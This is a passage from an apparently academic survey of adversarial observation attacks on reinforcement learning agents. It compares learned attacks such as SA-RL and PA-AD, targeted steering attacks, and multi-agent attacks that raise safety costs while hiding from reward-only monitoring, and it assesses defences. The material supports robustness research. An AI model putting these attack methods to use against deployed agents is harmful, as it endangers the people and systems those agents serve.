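The first policy is the best one when nobody interferes. The attacker defeats it by showing S1 as S2, so the agent stays where it should move, and showing S2 and S3 as S1, so it moves where it should stay. The agent never earns a point. The other policies lose nothing because they ignore the observation.

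The example also shows why defending an agent is hard. Always staying is best from S2 and S3 but earns nothing from S1, where choosing at random earns 50. Zhang and colleagues proved that no policy based only on the current observation is best from all three states. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that depends only on the current state, makes no random choices, and is best from every state.

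*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can be vulnerable even without a neural network. Its example is an agent that moves through a small grid and stores its policy as an exact table. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a target and loses 1 each time it hits a trap. The attacker can report the agent's position as any adjacent square. Without an attack, the agent walks straight to the target. Under the best attack, it repeatedly hits a trap and never reaches the target. Some of an agent's vulnerability therefore comes from a policy that relies on exact observations, and using a network with smoother outputs would not remove that part.

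### Training a network to attack

Atari and MuJoCo tasks have far too many states to list. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network as the attacker, using PPO. Sun and colleagues later named this method SA-RL. The training loop is short:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation.
2. Clipping brings the perturbed observation back inside the budget.
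3. The victim acts on it, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state.
4. The attacker records −r as its own reward, and PPO periodically updates its network.

The attacker needs neither the victim's gradients nor its weights. But it must run the victim for many episodes and see the rewards, which is much more access to the victim itself than Huang and colleagues' black-box attackers had. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing this attack because the guarantee applies to the exact solution, not to what a network learns.

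Sun and colleagues developed a different learned attack, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), and tested it in the same setting. The table combines results from the two papers and shows the average returns of vanilla PPO agents under both learned attacks and four earlier ones.

| Task | ε | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
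| Walker | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

SA-RL did more damage than every step-by-step attack on all four tasks. Under RS, the ant and the HalfCheetah (a two-legged running robot) more or less stopped moving and kept a small positive return, whereas SA-RL made them run in the wrong direction, so their returns were negative. Running the wrong way takes a long series of coordinated errors.

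It is safer to compare attacks within a single set of experiments than across papers. The hopper's unattacked return is practically the same here as in the 2020 experiments, but random noise with the same budget lowered it to 2,101 here and 2,915 there.

### Choosing a direction for the policy

SA-RL has to learn a perturbation for every input. This is manageable for the hopper, which has 11 inputs, but much harder for an Atari agent, which has 28,224. Sun and colleagues observed that a perturbation affects the return only through the victim's choice of action, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions. They therefore split the attack into two parts. A "director" learns by reinforcement learning how the victim's behaviour should change in each state. An "actor", which is an optimisation routine and does no learning, then uses the victim's gradients to find a perturbation that causes the change.

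The details depend on the victim's policy:

- If the victim always takes its top-scoring action, the director names a target action. The actor looks for the observation that puts the target's score as far as possible above the highest score of any other action.
- If the victim samples from action probabilities, the director outputs a list of changes that add up to zero. With three actions, (−1, 0.25, 0.75) means that the first should lose probability, and that a quarter of the loss should go to the second action and the rest to the third. The actor looks for the observation that moves the probabilities as far as possible in that proportion.
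- If the actions are continuous, the director outputs a target action, and the actor brings the victim's action as close to it as the budget allows.

Sun and colleagues proved that there is always a best attack that pushes as far as the budget allows in some direction, so the director never has to decide how far to push. Intuitively, if a shift in the victim's behaviour is harmful in a given state, a larger shift of the same kind is at least as harmful. They also proved that a perfect director and a perfect actor would together produce a best possible attack. In practice, the director is a trained network and the actor solves its problem only approximately.

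The benefit is clearest on Atari. The table shows average scores over 1,000 episodes for vanilla DQN agents. "Best action down" is Huang and colleagues' objective, and "lowest Q up" is Pattanaik and colleagues'.

| Game | ε | No attack | Random noise | Best action down | Lowest Q up | MAD | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
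| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 | 938 | 869 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 30 | 88 | 130 | 202 | 0 |

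PA-AD made the Pong agent lose every point with a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of a brightness step. SA-RL, which has the right objective in theory, did hardly better than random noise. It trained for as many steps as PA-AD, but that wasn't enough to learn a useful perturbation of a whole screen.

PA-AD was also the strongest attack in all six games that Sun and colleagues tested with A2C agents. But its lead over simpler methods was sometimes small. When they added momentum, which carries part of each gradient step over to the next, the attack on the best action reduced the DQN agent's Seaquest score to 2,337, compared with 2,304 for PA-AD.

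The MuJoCo results are less one-sided. PA-AD did far more damage than SA-RL on the ant, which has 111 inputs, and on the hopper, which has the fewest inputs of the four, but it did less than SA-RL on the HalfCheetah. The ant result is what one would expect if PA-AD's main advantage is that it copes better with long observations, but the other two show that observation size doesn't fully explain which method does more damage. Both methods search for the same worst case, so whenever their results differ, at least one of them has failed to find it. An agent's return under any attack is only an upper bound on its return in the true worst case.

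PA-AD needs the victim's weights, which a developer testing an agent has but an outsider often lacks. SA-RL can work without them if the attacker can train against the victim.

### Steering the agent to a chosen state

An attacker may want to cause a specific outcome, not just a low score. In their enchanting attack, Lin and colleagues try to bring the agent to a chosen state within a set number of steps, H. They compare this to making a self-driving car hit a particular obstacle.

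The attacker first plans as if it controlled the agent. A separate network, trained on video of the game, predicts the screen that a series of actions would produce. The attacker samples 2,000 series of H actions and compares each predicted final screen with the target screen by ℓ2 distance. It keeps the 400 closest, samples new series that resemble them, and repeats this a few times. Carlini and Wagner's optimiser then computes a perturbation meant to make the agent take the first action of the best series. After the agent acts, the attacker plans again from the actual new state, so a failed perturbation or a wrong prediction does not necessarily ruin the attack.

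Lin and colleagues report a success rate of more than 70%. The method needs a good prediction model, and the ℓ2 distance may be a poor measure when the important object is small. For example, two Pong screens with the ball in different places differ in only a few pixels. CopyCAT, described earlier, avoids both problems by taking its intended actions from a second trained policy, but the attacker must have a policy that behaves the way the attacker wants.

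### Attacks on safety instead of reward

All the learned attacks above measure success by how much reward the agent loses. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent also has a safety cost, a separate running total of events such as collisions, and training keeps its expected value below a limit. Staying under the limit often means giving up some reward. An attacker can exploit this by pushing the agent toward riskier actions that earn more reward. The safety cost then rises along with the reward, so someone who monitors only the reward sees nothing wrong.

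Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended this kind of attack to teams. The attacker perturbs the observations of a few randomly selected agents, while the rest see the truth. Unaffected teammates may compensate for a dangerous action, for example by moving out of the way, and the authors call this cooperative resistance. Their MinMax attack allows for it when it selects target actions for the compromised agents:

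$$a_M^* = \arg\max_{a_M}\;\min_{\nu}\; Q\big(s,\,a_M,\,a_U+\nu\big)$$

Here a_M is the actions of the compromised agents, and a_U is the usual actions of the others. The bounded adjustment ν is the teammates' best response. The attacker chooses the actions that leave Q highest after that response, then uses projected gradient steps to find perturbations that push the compromised agents toward those actions. In the MinMax-C version, Q is a critic that predicts safety cost. MinMax-R uses the reward critic instead, on the reasoning that high-reward actions are often unsafe and make the attack hard to notice.

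The next table shows results from a task in which six agents jointly control simulated robot hands. Three of the agents are compromised, and ε is 0.06. Each cell gives the reward followed by the safety cost, for teams trained with four different algorithms. Max-Cost is an earlier attack that also uses the cost critic but doesn't account for how the teammates respond.

| Training algorithm | No attack | Random noise | Max-Cost | MinMax-C |
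|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526 / 66 | 497 / 129 | 528 / 123 | 538 / 130 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 619 / 0 | 597 / 0 | 624 / 19 | 627 / 21 |
| WCMASAC | 633 / 7 | 610 / 8 | 630 / 21 | 635 / 26 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543 / 27 | 502 / 47 | 547 / 42 | 552 / 47 |

MinMax-C raised the safety cost for all four teams without lowering the reward. For the teams trained with MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random noise raised the cost just as much, but it also reduced the reward by 5 to 8%, so the computed attack's advantage was that it was harder to notice. For the other two teams, noise had little or no effect on safety, and only the computed attacks caused much harm.

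The improvement over Max-Cost is modest. For MACPO, the costs of 130 and 123 each vary by about 40, so the evidence that allowing for teammates' responses strengthens an attack is weaker than the evidence that such attacks can go unnoticed. Zhu and colleagues also give the attacker full access to the whole team's state and to the policies and critics. With two compromised agents, the MinMax attack took about 0.6 seconds per step, several hundred times as long as FGSM took for a Pong agent.

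## How the damage grows with the size of the perturbation

An attacker's control over the agent grows with ε, the maximum size of the perturbation, from none at ε = 0 to almost total when the attacker can repaint the whole screen. A graph of average return against ε shows how large a perturbation is needed to cause a given amount of damage. Its shape depends on how large a perturbation it takes to change each action and how much reward the agent loses when an action changes.

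### When an action changes

Take an agent that always picks the action with the highest score, as DQN does. Its action margin m(s) is the gap between the score of its preferred action and that of the runner-up. For a small perturbation δ, the linear approximation gives

$$m(s+\delta) \approx m(s) + \nabla_s m \cdot \delta$$

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker lowers the margin most by moving every input by ε against the sign of its gradient. This reduces the margin by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, so the runner-up overtakes the preferred action once

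$$\varepsilon > \frac{m(s)}{\|\nabla_s m(s)\|_1}$$

The right-hand side is the state's flip threshold, which can be very small. For example, suppose an Atari agent has a margin of 0.05, and its gradient has an average magnitude of 0.002 over the 28,224 inputs. The gradient's ℓ1 norm is then about 56, and the threshold is 0.05 / 56, or about 0.0009, which is less than a quarter of a brightness step. If all the gradients have equal magnitude, a random pattern of +ε and −ε typically has 1/168 of the effect, so it would need an ε of about 0.15, or 38 brightness steps, to have the same effect.

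An action ranked below the runner-up can be the first to overtake the agent's preferred action. If it is 0.08 behind and the gradient of that gap has an ℓ1 norm of 120, it takes the lead at a perturbation size of about 0.0007 (0.08 divided by 120). The threshold is therefore the smallest ratio of gap to gradient norm over all the other actions.

The formula assumes an attacker who uses the budget optimally. FGSM with Huang and colleagues' loss pushes the policy toward all the other actions at once, so it may need a larger ε. A transferred perturbation with a tenth of the white-box effect needs an ε ten times as large, about 0.009 in the example. If an attack is equally inefficient in every state, its damage curve has the same shape as the optimal attacker's but is stretched toward larger values of ε.

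An agent that samples its actions from a softmax has no flip threshold, so its behaviour changes gradually as ε grows. If it has two actions whose softmax inputs differ by 0.05, it takes the preferred one 51.2% of the time. The ε that would flip a DQN agent's choice in that state, and so change its behaviour there completely, only lowers this to 50%.

### From changed actions to lost return

Each state has its own threshold, so a larger ε changes more actions. For a DQN agent, the first actions to change are often the least important ones. Where the choice of action hardly matters, the Q-values should be nearly equal, so the margin is small and the threshold is low. If the Q-values are accurate, the margin is also the reward the agent loses by taking the second-best action once. A small ε therefore mostly causes mistakes that lose little reward. This is only a tendency, because the network's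 estimates can be wrong and some states have much steeper gradients than others.

Small margins between action scores may also help explain a finding by Sun and colleagues. They report that reinforcement learning agents can be more vulnerable than image classifiers, and attribute this to differences in loss and architecture. A classifier's usual training loss keeps pushing the correct label's score above the others. Q-learning instead fits each action's score to its expected return, and different actions may have similar expected returns.

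How steeply the return falls also depends on how many mistakes the agent can make before it loses a point. The following table uses invented thresholds for the earlier example of an episode with 50 decisive steps in ten runs of five. As before, the agent loses a point in the unforgiving game if it takes one wrong action at a decisive step, and in the forgiving game only if it takes at least three in the same run.

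| ε | Decisive actions changed | Expected loss, unforgiving game (of 50) | Expected loss, forgiving game (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 10% | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 30% | 15 | 1.6 |
| 0.0015 | 50% | 25 | 5.0 |
| 0.002 | 70% | 35 | 8.4 |
| 0.004 | 90% | 45 | 9.9 |
| 0.008 | 99% | 49.5 | 10.0 |

In the unforgiving game, the loss rises in proportion to the share of changed actions. In the forgiving game, the loss stays near zero at first, then rises from 0.1 to 8.4 points as ε grows fourfold. This calculation treats the five steps of a run as independent, but successive frames look alike, so their thresholds are probably similar, which makes the rise less steep. If all five steps of a run had the same threshold, the loss would be 1 point at ε = 0.0005, 3 points at 0.001 and 7 points at 0.002.

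In a task where the agent can't recover from a serious mistake, the curve can start to fall almost immediately, because even rare mistakes can greatly reduce the average score. The walking robot from the earlier example earns a point at each of 1,000 steps until it falls over. If the attack gives it a 0.01% chance of falling at each step, it loses 48 points on average. It loses 368 points if the chance is 0.1%, and 901 if the chance is 1%.

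The damage stops growing once the agent's score reaches the game's minimum, which is −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway. Some MuJoCo tasks have no obvious minimum, because a robot that runs in the wrong direction earns negative rewards. The damage can also level off above the minimum if the attack doesn't control which action the agent takes. For example, pushing the agent away from its preferred action may only make it play at random, which still earns some points in many games.

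### Why a measured curve can rise

The best possible attacker never does less damage with a larger budget, because every perturbation within the smaller budget is also within the larger one. Real attacks have no such guarantee. FGSM always takes a single step of full size ε, so it can overshoot. Suppose that another action's score overtakes the original's at ε = 0.001, but the original action scores highest again from ε = 0.003 because some of the network's units have switched on or off. FGSM then changes the action at ε = 0.002 but not at ε = 0.004.

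Kos and Song mapped the agent's actions around one Pong frame and found that they formed patches, even after merging actions with the same effect on the paddle. This suggests that a longer step along the FGSM direction can pass through a patch of harmful actions and end in a harmless one.

Multi-step attacks reduce this problem but may not use the whole budget. By default, the PGD attack in *RoAd-RL* takes ten steps of ε/10 each, so without a random start, an input reaches its limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. Learned attacks instead require training a separate attacker network for each ε, and training may go badly for one of them.

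Chance also affects the measurements, so a small rise in score between two neighbouring values of ε is not evidence that the attack became weaker. Huang and colleagues averaged ten episodes for each point on their curves. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, an unattacked DQN agent's Seaquest scores averaged 10,650, with a standard deviation of 2,716. An average over ten episodes with that spread would have a standard error of about 860 points, or 8%.

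### Random noise and computed perturbations

Comparing an attack with random noise shows how much of the damage comes from the direction of the perturbation and how much from its size. Kos and Song made this comparison on Pong with one A3C agent, whose input was a single greyscale frame of 42 by 42 pixels. They added a random amount between 0 and β to each pixel. Noise with β up to 0.02 had little effect on performance, but noise with β of at least 0.05 severely reduced it. They tested the FGSM attack at ε = 0.001 and 0.005.

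They describe computed perturbations as "an order of magnitude more effective" in the introduction and "orders of magnitude" more effective in the results section. Both claims rest on these few settings. Noise became harmful between 0.02 and 0.05, and FGSM already worked at 0.001, so noise had to be between 20 and 50 times as large. The true ratio may be higher, because they didn't look for the smallest ε at which FGSM works.

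ε and β also measure different things. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full ε, whereas the noise changes a pixel by β/2 on average. The ratio of the root mean square changes per pixel is only about 12 to 29. The noise is also never negative, so at β = 0.05 it brightens the whole frame by an average of 0.025. Some of the harm may come from this brightening, so noise centered on zero would have been a cleaner test.

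Zhang and colleagues compared noise and attacks with the same ℓ∞ limit. The table shows the average returns of their vanilla DDPG agents on five MuJoCo tasks. The last column gives the return under whichever of their five attacks did the most damage.

| Task | Inputs | ε | No attack | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 17 | 0.05 | 1,870 | 1,828 | 790 |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,302 | 3,086 | 606 |
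| Ant | 111 | 0.2 | 1,487 | 1,473 | 142 |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 |
| Reacher | 11 | 1.5 | −4.4 | −8.7 | −27.9 |

Noise made little difference except on Reacher, where a simulated arm has to touch a target. The walker's result is less certain than the others because its returns vary so much between episodes, with standard deviations of about 1,000 or more.

Independent noise left the pendulum with a perfect score, probably because it pushes the pendulum one way and then the other, so most of its effects cancel. The number of inputs can't explain why noise is so harmless in these tasks. In the linear approximation, a random pattern of +ε and −ε has 1/168 of FGSM's effect on an Atari screen, but typically half of it on the pendulum's four inputs. The MAD attack, which looks for the largest change in the action, also left the score perfect. A large change does no lasting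 harm if the next one reverses it. Robust Sarsa cut the return to 92. It looks for actions that lower the future return, which should make its errors more likely to add up.

### A limit on the lost return

The linear approximation gives no guarantee about the return. Zhang and colleagues proved one that holds for any policy and for the best possible attacker. It uses the total variation distance D between two sets of action probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If an agent chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and a perturbation changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, the distance is 0.1. With V for the value of a state without an attack and Ṽ for its value under the best attack, they showed that

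$$\max_s \big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big] \;\le\; \alpha \,\max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

R_max is the largest absolute one-step reward, and B(s) is again the set of observations within the budget. The right-hand side depends on ε only through B(s). A larger ε enlarges this set, which lets the attacker move the action probabilities further.

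The guarantee is very weak in practice. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800. Discounted returns then lie between −100 and 100, so an attack can't reduce the return by more than 200. The formula improves on this limit only if the distance stays below about 0.01 in every state. Rescaling the rewards doesn't help, because it changes α and the largest possible loss by the same factor.

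The large constant can be explained with a rough argument. At each step, the attack changes the agent's action with probability at most D. A different action can lower the value by at most 200, and the discounted steps add up to 100 full steps. The total loss is therefore at most 100 × 200 × D, or 20,000 D. To lose that much, the agent would need to fall from the best possible future to the worst at every step, which can't happen repeatedly unless it recovers each time.

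In the three-state example from the previous section, the limit is exact for one agent and loose for another. The agent that chooses at random ignores its observation, so its distance is 0 and the formula correctly gives a loss of 0. The agent with the best unattacked policy has a distance of 1, and its loss under attack is 100, far below the limit of 19,800.

For a DQN agent, the distance in each state is 1 if a perturbation of size up to ε can change the action and 0 otherwise. A single state with a distance of 1 makes the guarantee useless, even if the agent never visits that state. For a stochastic policy, the distance grows more gradually with ε. With two actions and the illustrative gradient from the Atari example, it is about 14ε when the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the guarantee stops being useful at an ε of about 0.0007.

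Even agents with protection can fall far outside the useful range. For PPO agents trained to resist perturbations, Zhang and colleagues computed upper limits on the KL divergence of 0.12 for the hopper and 0.10 for the walker. By a standard inequality,

$$D \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

the distance could be as large as 0.25 and 0.22. The real distances may be smaller, since these are only upper limits, but the computed limits are more than 20 times too large to guarantee anything about the return at γ = 0.99.

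The inequality also gives only an upper bound on the damage, so a large change in behaviour may do little or no harm. On the vanilla PPO walker, for instance, the MAD attack lowered the return by only about 3%. In practice, the result is useful as a reason to train agents whose action probabilities change little under perturbation.

### Measured curves

Huang and colleagues plotted average return against ε for all twelve combinations of game and training algorithm, with a separate curve for each norm. They did the same for transferred perturbations. In many of the white-box cases, an ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.001 was enough to halve the return. Zhang and colleagues made similar plots for PPO agents on MuJoCo tasks, and Sun and colleagues made them for DQN and A2C agents on Atari and PPO agents on MuJoCo.

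None of these studies gives a full table of returns for an unprotected agent at several budgets, but results from different experiments on Pong roughly show where the curve falls. All the agents in the next table were vanilla DQN agents that scored 21 without an attack. They were different agents, so the rows only approximate a single curve.

| ε | Brightness steps | Attack | Return | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
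| 0.0002 | 0.05 | Random noise | 21 | Sun and colleagues |
| 0.0002 | 0.05 | FGSM, away from the best action | −10 | Sun and colleagues |
| 0.0002 | 0.05 | PA-AD | −21 | Sun and colleagues |
| 0.0039 | 1 | Ten-step PGD | −21 | Zhang and colleagues |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | FGSM | −21 | Tekgul and colleagues |

At a budget of 0.0002, FGSM caused about three quarters of the greatest possible loss, and PA-AD caused all of it. The illustrative network described earlier would change its action at this budget only where the margin was below about 0.011. Real Pong agents must therefore have smaller margins or steeper gradients than this network at many of the timesteps that affect the score.

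The common test budget of 1/255 is about 20 times the budget PA-AD needed. At 1/255, the curve for an unprotected Pong agent is flat, so a test there can't show which of two strong attacks is better or whether one unprotected agent is slightly more robust than another.

Attacks on protected agents need larger budgets to do damage. Sun and colleagues tested agents that Oikarinen and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations with a method called RADIAL. The table gives average scores over 50 episodes at two budgets. Every attack except random noise used 30 PGD steps.

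| Agent and game | ε | No attack | Random noise | Best action down | Best action down, with momentum | MAD | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 1/255 | 39,102 | 41,584 | 41,824 | 42,330 | 42,014 | 38,214 |
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 3/255 | 39,102 | 23,766 | 9,808 | 35,598 | 18,994 | 1,366 |
| RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist | 1/255 | 1,060 | 1,037 | 991 | 988 | 1,042 | 999 |
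| RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist | 3/255 | 1,060 | 1,011 | 801 | 460 | 1,023 | 397 |
| RADIAL-A3C, RoadRunner | 1/255 | 30,854 | 30,828 | 31,296 | 31,132 | 32,038 | 30,550 |
| RADIAL-A3C, RoadRunner | 3/255 | 30,854 | 30,690 | 30,198 | 29,936 | 31,170 | 29,768 |
| RADIAL-A3C, BankHeist | 1/255 | 847 | 847 | 847 | 848 | 848 | 848 |
| RADIAL-A3C, BankHeist | 3/255 | 847 | 848 | 644 | 822 | 834 | 620 |

Under PA-AD, the RADIAL-DQN agent on RoadRunner lost 2% of its score at a budget of 1/255 and 97% at 3/255. The RADIAL-A3C agent on the same game lost less than 4% at either budget. The two agents would look about equally robust, relative to their own scores, if they were tested only at 1/255.

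The ranking of the attacks by damage also changes. Adding momentum made the attack on the best action much weaker against RADIAL-DQN on RoadRunner at 3/255 but much stronger on BankHeist. On RoadRunner at that budget, random noise did more damage than the attack with momentum. It also did more than pushing the agent toward the action with the lowest Q-value, which left a score of 39,866. Noise of a few brightness levels can therefore harm some agents, although Kos and Song's Pong agent tolerated noise of up to 0.02.

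Several scores at 1/255 are higher than the score without an attack. For RADIAL-DQN on RoadRunner, random noise appears to raise the score by about 2,500 points. This increase could easily be chance, because the unattacked scores have a standard deviation of 13,727, which gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of about 2,300.

Results at a single budget can be misleading, so some researchers summarise the whole curve of return against ε. The benchmark *RoAd-RL* can run an attack at several budgets and report the area under this curve, but the result depends on the range of ε. Suppose one agent keeps its full return up to ε = 0.03 and then loses everything, while another loses exactly half its return at every ε above zero. Between 0 and 0.05, the first agent has 60% of the maximum area and the second has 50%. Between 0 and 0.1, the first has 30% and the second still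 has 50%, so the ranking reverses.

### How a stronger attack moves the curve

A stronger attack does the same damage at a smaller ε, which moves the curve to the left. It can do this by changing more actions with the same budget, as PGD may do by following the gradient more closely than FGSM, or by steering the agent toward more harmful actions, as Robust Sarsa and PA-AD try to do. On the inverted pendulum, for example, the curve had nearly reached zero at ε = 0.3 under Robust Sarsa but hadn't begun to fall under the critic attack or MAD.

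PA-AD generally did more damage than the other attacks across the range of budgets that Sun and colleagues plotted. Zhang and colleagues found that Robust Sarsa, alone or combined with MAD, was usually the strongest of their five attacks across different budgets, although MAD also did well against vanilla agents.

For a learned attack, the position of the curve also depends on how much effort the researcher puts into training the attacker. Sun and colleagues trained attackers against the walker at ε = 0.05 with 216 combinations of training settings. Most SA-RL attackers left the agent with a return between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the unattacked average of 4,472. Only one reduced it to between 1,000 and 2,000. PA-AD was less sensitive to the settings. About 10% of them reduced the return to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10% to between 1,000 and 2,000. Someone who tried a single setting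 of SA-RL would probably have concluded that this agent was robust.

Repeating an experiment can also change which attack looks stronger. At ε = 0.075, SA-RL reduced the return of Sun and colleagues' vanilla PPO hopper to 636, and PA-AD reduced it to 160. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, SA-RL reduced a similar agent's return to 79, and PA-AD reduced it to only 823. Both agents earned a little over 3,000 without an attack. Differences between the two trained victims, or in how well each attacker trained, could explain the reversal.

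No single attack is sure to find the worst case, so the most cautious estimate at each ε is the lowest return under any attack tried so far, including attacks with a smaller budget. A curve built this way can't rise with ε, apart from sampling error, and new attacks can lower it but not raise it.

### Why the same ε means different things

The flip threshold helps explain why budgets are hard to compare across tasks. It equals the margin divided by the total effect of moving every input by one unit. Multiplying all the agent's scores by ten leaves the threshold unchanged, because the margin and that effect both grow tenfold. But the threshold does depend on the unit of the inputs. One brightness step is 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. Hussenot and colleagues used the larger scale, so their ε of 0.2 corresponds to about 0.0008 on the scale Huang and colleagues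 used.

For their MuJoCo agents, Zhang and colleagues measured perturbations in standard deviations. For the DDPG agents, they calculated each input's standard deviation from the unattacked play of a vanilla agent. A budget of 0.05 for the walker therefore lets the attacker change each reading by up to 5% of its standard deviation. If a joint hardly moves in normal walking, the attacker can change its reading only slightly in physical units. An agent with a different gait would give different standard deviations, so the same budget would permit different physical changes.

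Most of the normalised MuJoCo budgets lie between 0.05 and 0.2, but the one for Reacher is 1.5. If a reading followed a bell curve, about 87% of its values would lie within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean. The attacker could then replace the true reading with the average most of the time. This distorts the agent's information much more than changing a game screen by one brightness step, which a person wouldn't notice. Even random noise doubled the arm's loss on Reacher, from −4.4 to −8.7.

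The number of inputs also matters, because the attacker can combine small changes across them. With a budget of 1/255, the changes to an Atari stack can add up to 110 times the full range of a pixel. The walker's budget of ε = 0.05 is nominally more than ten times as large, but the walker has only 17 inputs, so the changes add up to at most 0.85 standard deviations.

The same perturbation budget can mean different things even within Atari. Zhang and colleagues trained their agents without stacking frames, while the vanilla DQN agents of Sun and colleagues received four frames at once. Kos and Song's Pong agent had 1,764 inputs, a sixteenth as many as the agents in Huang and colleagues' experiments. An ε of 0.001 is therefore not the same test for all these agents, although fewer inputs don't necessarily make an agent proportionally safer.

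The vertical axis of the curve causes similar problems. *On the Tension* measures robustness as the change in return divided by the return without an attack. By this measure, the vanilla walker scored −0.93 and the ant −1.58, which is below −1 because the ant's return under attack was negative. Complete failure would give −1 on Freeway, where the score falls from 34 to 0, but −2 on Pong, where it falls from 21 to −21. On Reacher, returns are negative even without an attack, so the formula gives a positive value when the return falls, as if the attack had helped. For Zhang and colleagues' vanilla DDPG agent, that value is about +5.4. Korkmaz's impact measure avoids this by dividing the lost score by the largest possible loss, but it requires an estimate of the worst score the agent can get.

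## How agents trained to resist these attacks fare

### Retraining on attacked frames

An obvious defence is to perturb the agent's observations during training, so that it learns to act well despite the perturbations. This method, called adversarial training, is a standard defence for image classifiers. Kos and Song tried it in 2017 on their A3C agent for Pong. They first trained the agent normally until it played as well as it could, then continued training with either FGSM perturbations (ε = 0.001 or 0.005) or random noise (β = 0.05 or 0.1) in every frame, and finally froze the network and attacked it with FGSM.

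When the perturbations used in retraining were large enough, the agent learned to resist FGSM, even when the attack was much stronger or weaker than the one it had trained on. Retraining on FGSM perturbations seemed to work better than retraining on noise. Kos and Song called these results preliminary and warned that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still succeed. Their map of the agent's actions around a single Pong frame supports this warning. After retraining, the map had even more small patches of different actions than before, so harmful actions probably still lay close to the original frame, and FGSM's single step may just have stopped landing on them.

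Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial training against stronger attacks and found it mostly ineffective. They trained DQN agents with half of the frames under attack, then attacked them with ten-step PGD at ε = 1/255. The agents scored −21 on Pong and 0 on Freeway, the same as vanilla agents. They also played worse without an attack, scoring 10 on Pong and 25 on Freeway, compared with 21 and 34 for vanilla agents. Behzadan and Munir had earlier reported a better result for this kind of training on Pong, but their agent scored only −5 under attack.

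PPO agents did even worse. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training steps, the hopper's natural reward fell from 3,168 to 174, and when they attacked every step, it fell to 6. The walker's return was negative in both cases. These agents had hardly learned their tasks, so an attack had little performance left to reduce.

### Why the method works for classifiers and fails here

An attack during training can limit what a reinforcement learning agent learns, because the agent has to collect its own data. If the attack makes the hopper fall after a few steps, the agent gets no practice at the steps that would have followed, and most of its data shows only how it falls. A classifier's training set, by contrast, stays the same however badly the classifier performs, and if it mislabels a perturbed picture, training can still use the true label to correct the weights.

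An attack may also leave the agent with no successful behavior to learn. A small perturbation normally leaves an image's true label unchanged, but it can remove information that an agent needs. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. In open terrain, the agent can do without accurate observations for a while and recover later. On the bridge, a strong enough attack makes crossing practically impossible, however long the agent trains. A weaker attack would leave the task solvable but might be too mild elsewhere to teach the agent anything, so a single attack strength may not suit the whole task.

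The walker results show that agents are much more vulnerable to attack while learning than after training. Zhang and colleagues trained a walker under the critic attack, and it never learned to walk, even though the same attack barely harms a vanilla walker that has finished training. A beginner can't correct small errors the way a competent agent can, so it may never become competent if the attack starts too early.

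This may help explain why Kos and Song had more success, because they started with an agent that already played well. They also used a weaker test, a different training algorithm and only one game, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other.

### Penalising changes in behaviour

Zhang and colleagues instead let the agent play on true observations during training, so the attack can't cut episodes short. They add a term to the training loss, called a regulariser, that penalises the policy if a perturbation within the budget could change its behaviour much. The idea follows from their bound on the lost return, which shrinks as the policy's action probabilities become less sensitive to perturbations.

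For DQN, the regulariser compares Q-values at the worst permitted observation:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{DQN}} = \sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\;-c\Big\}$$

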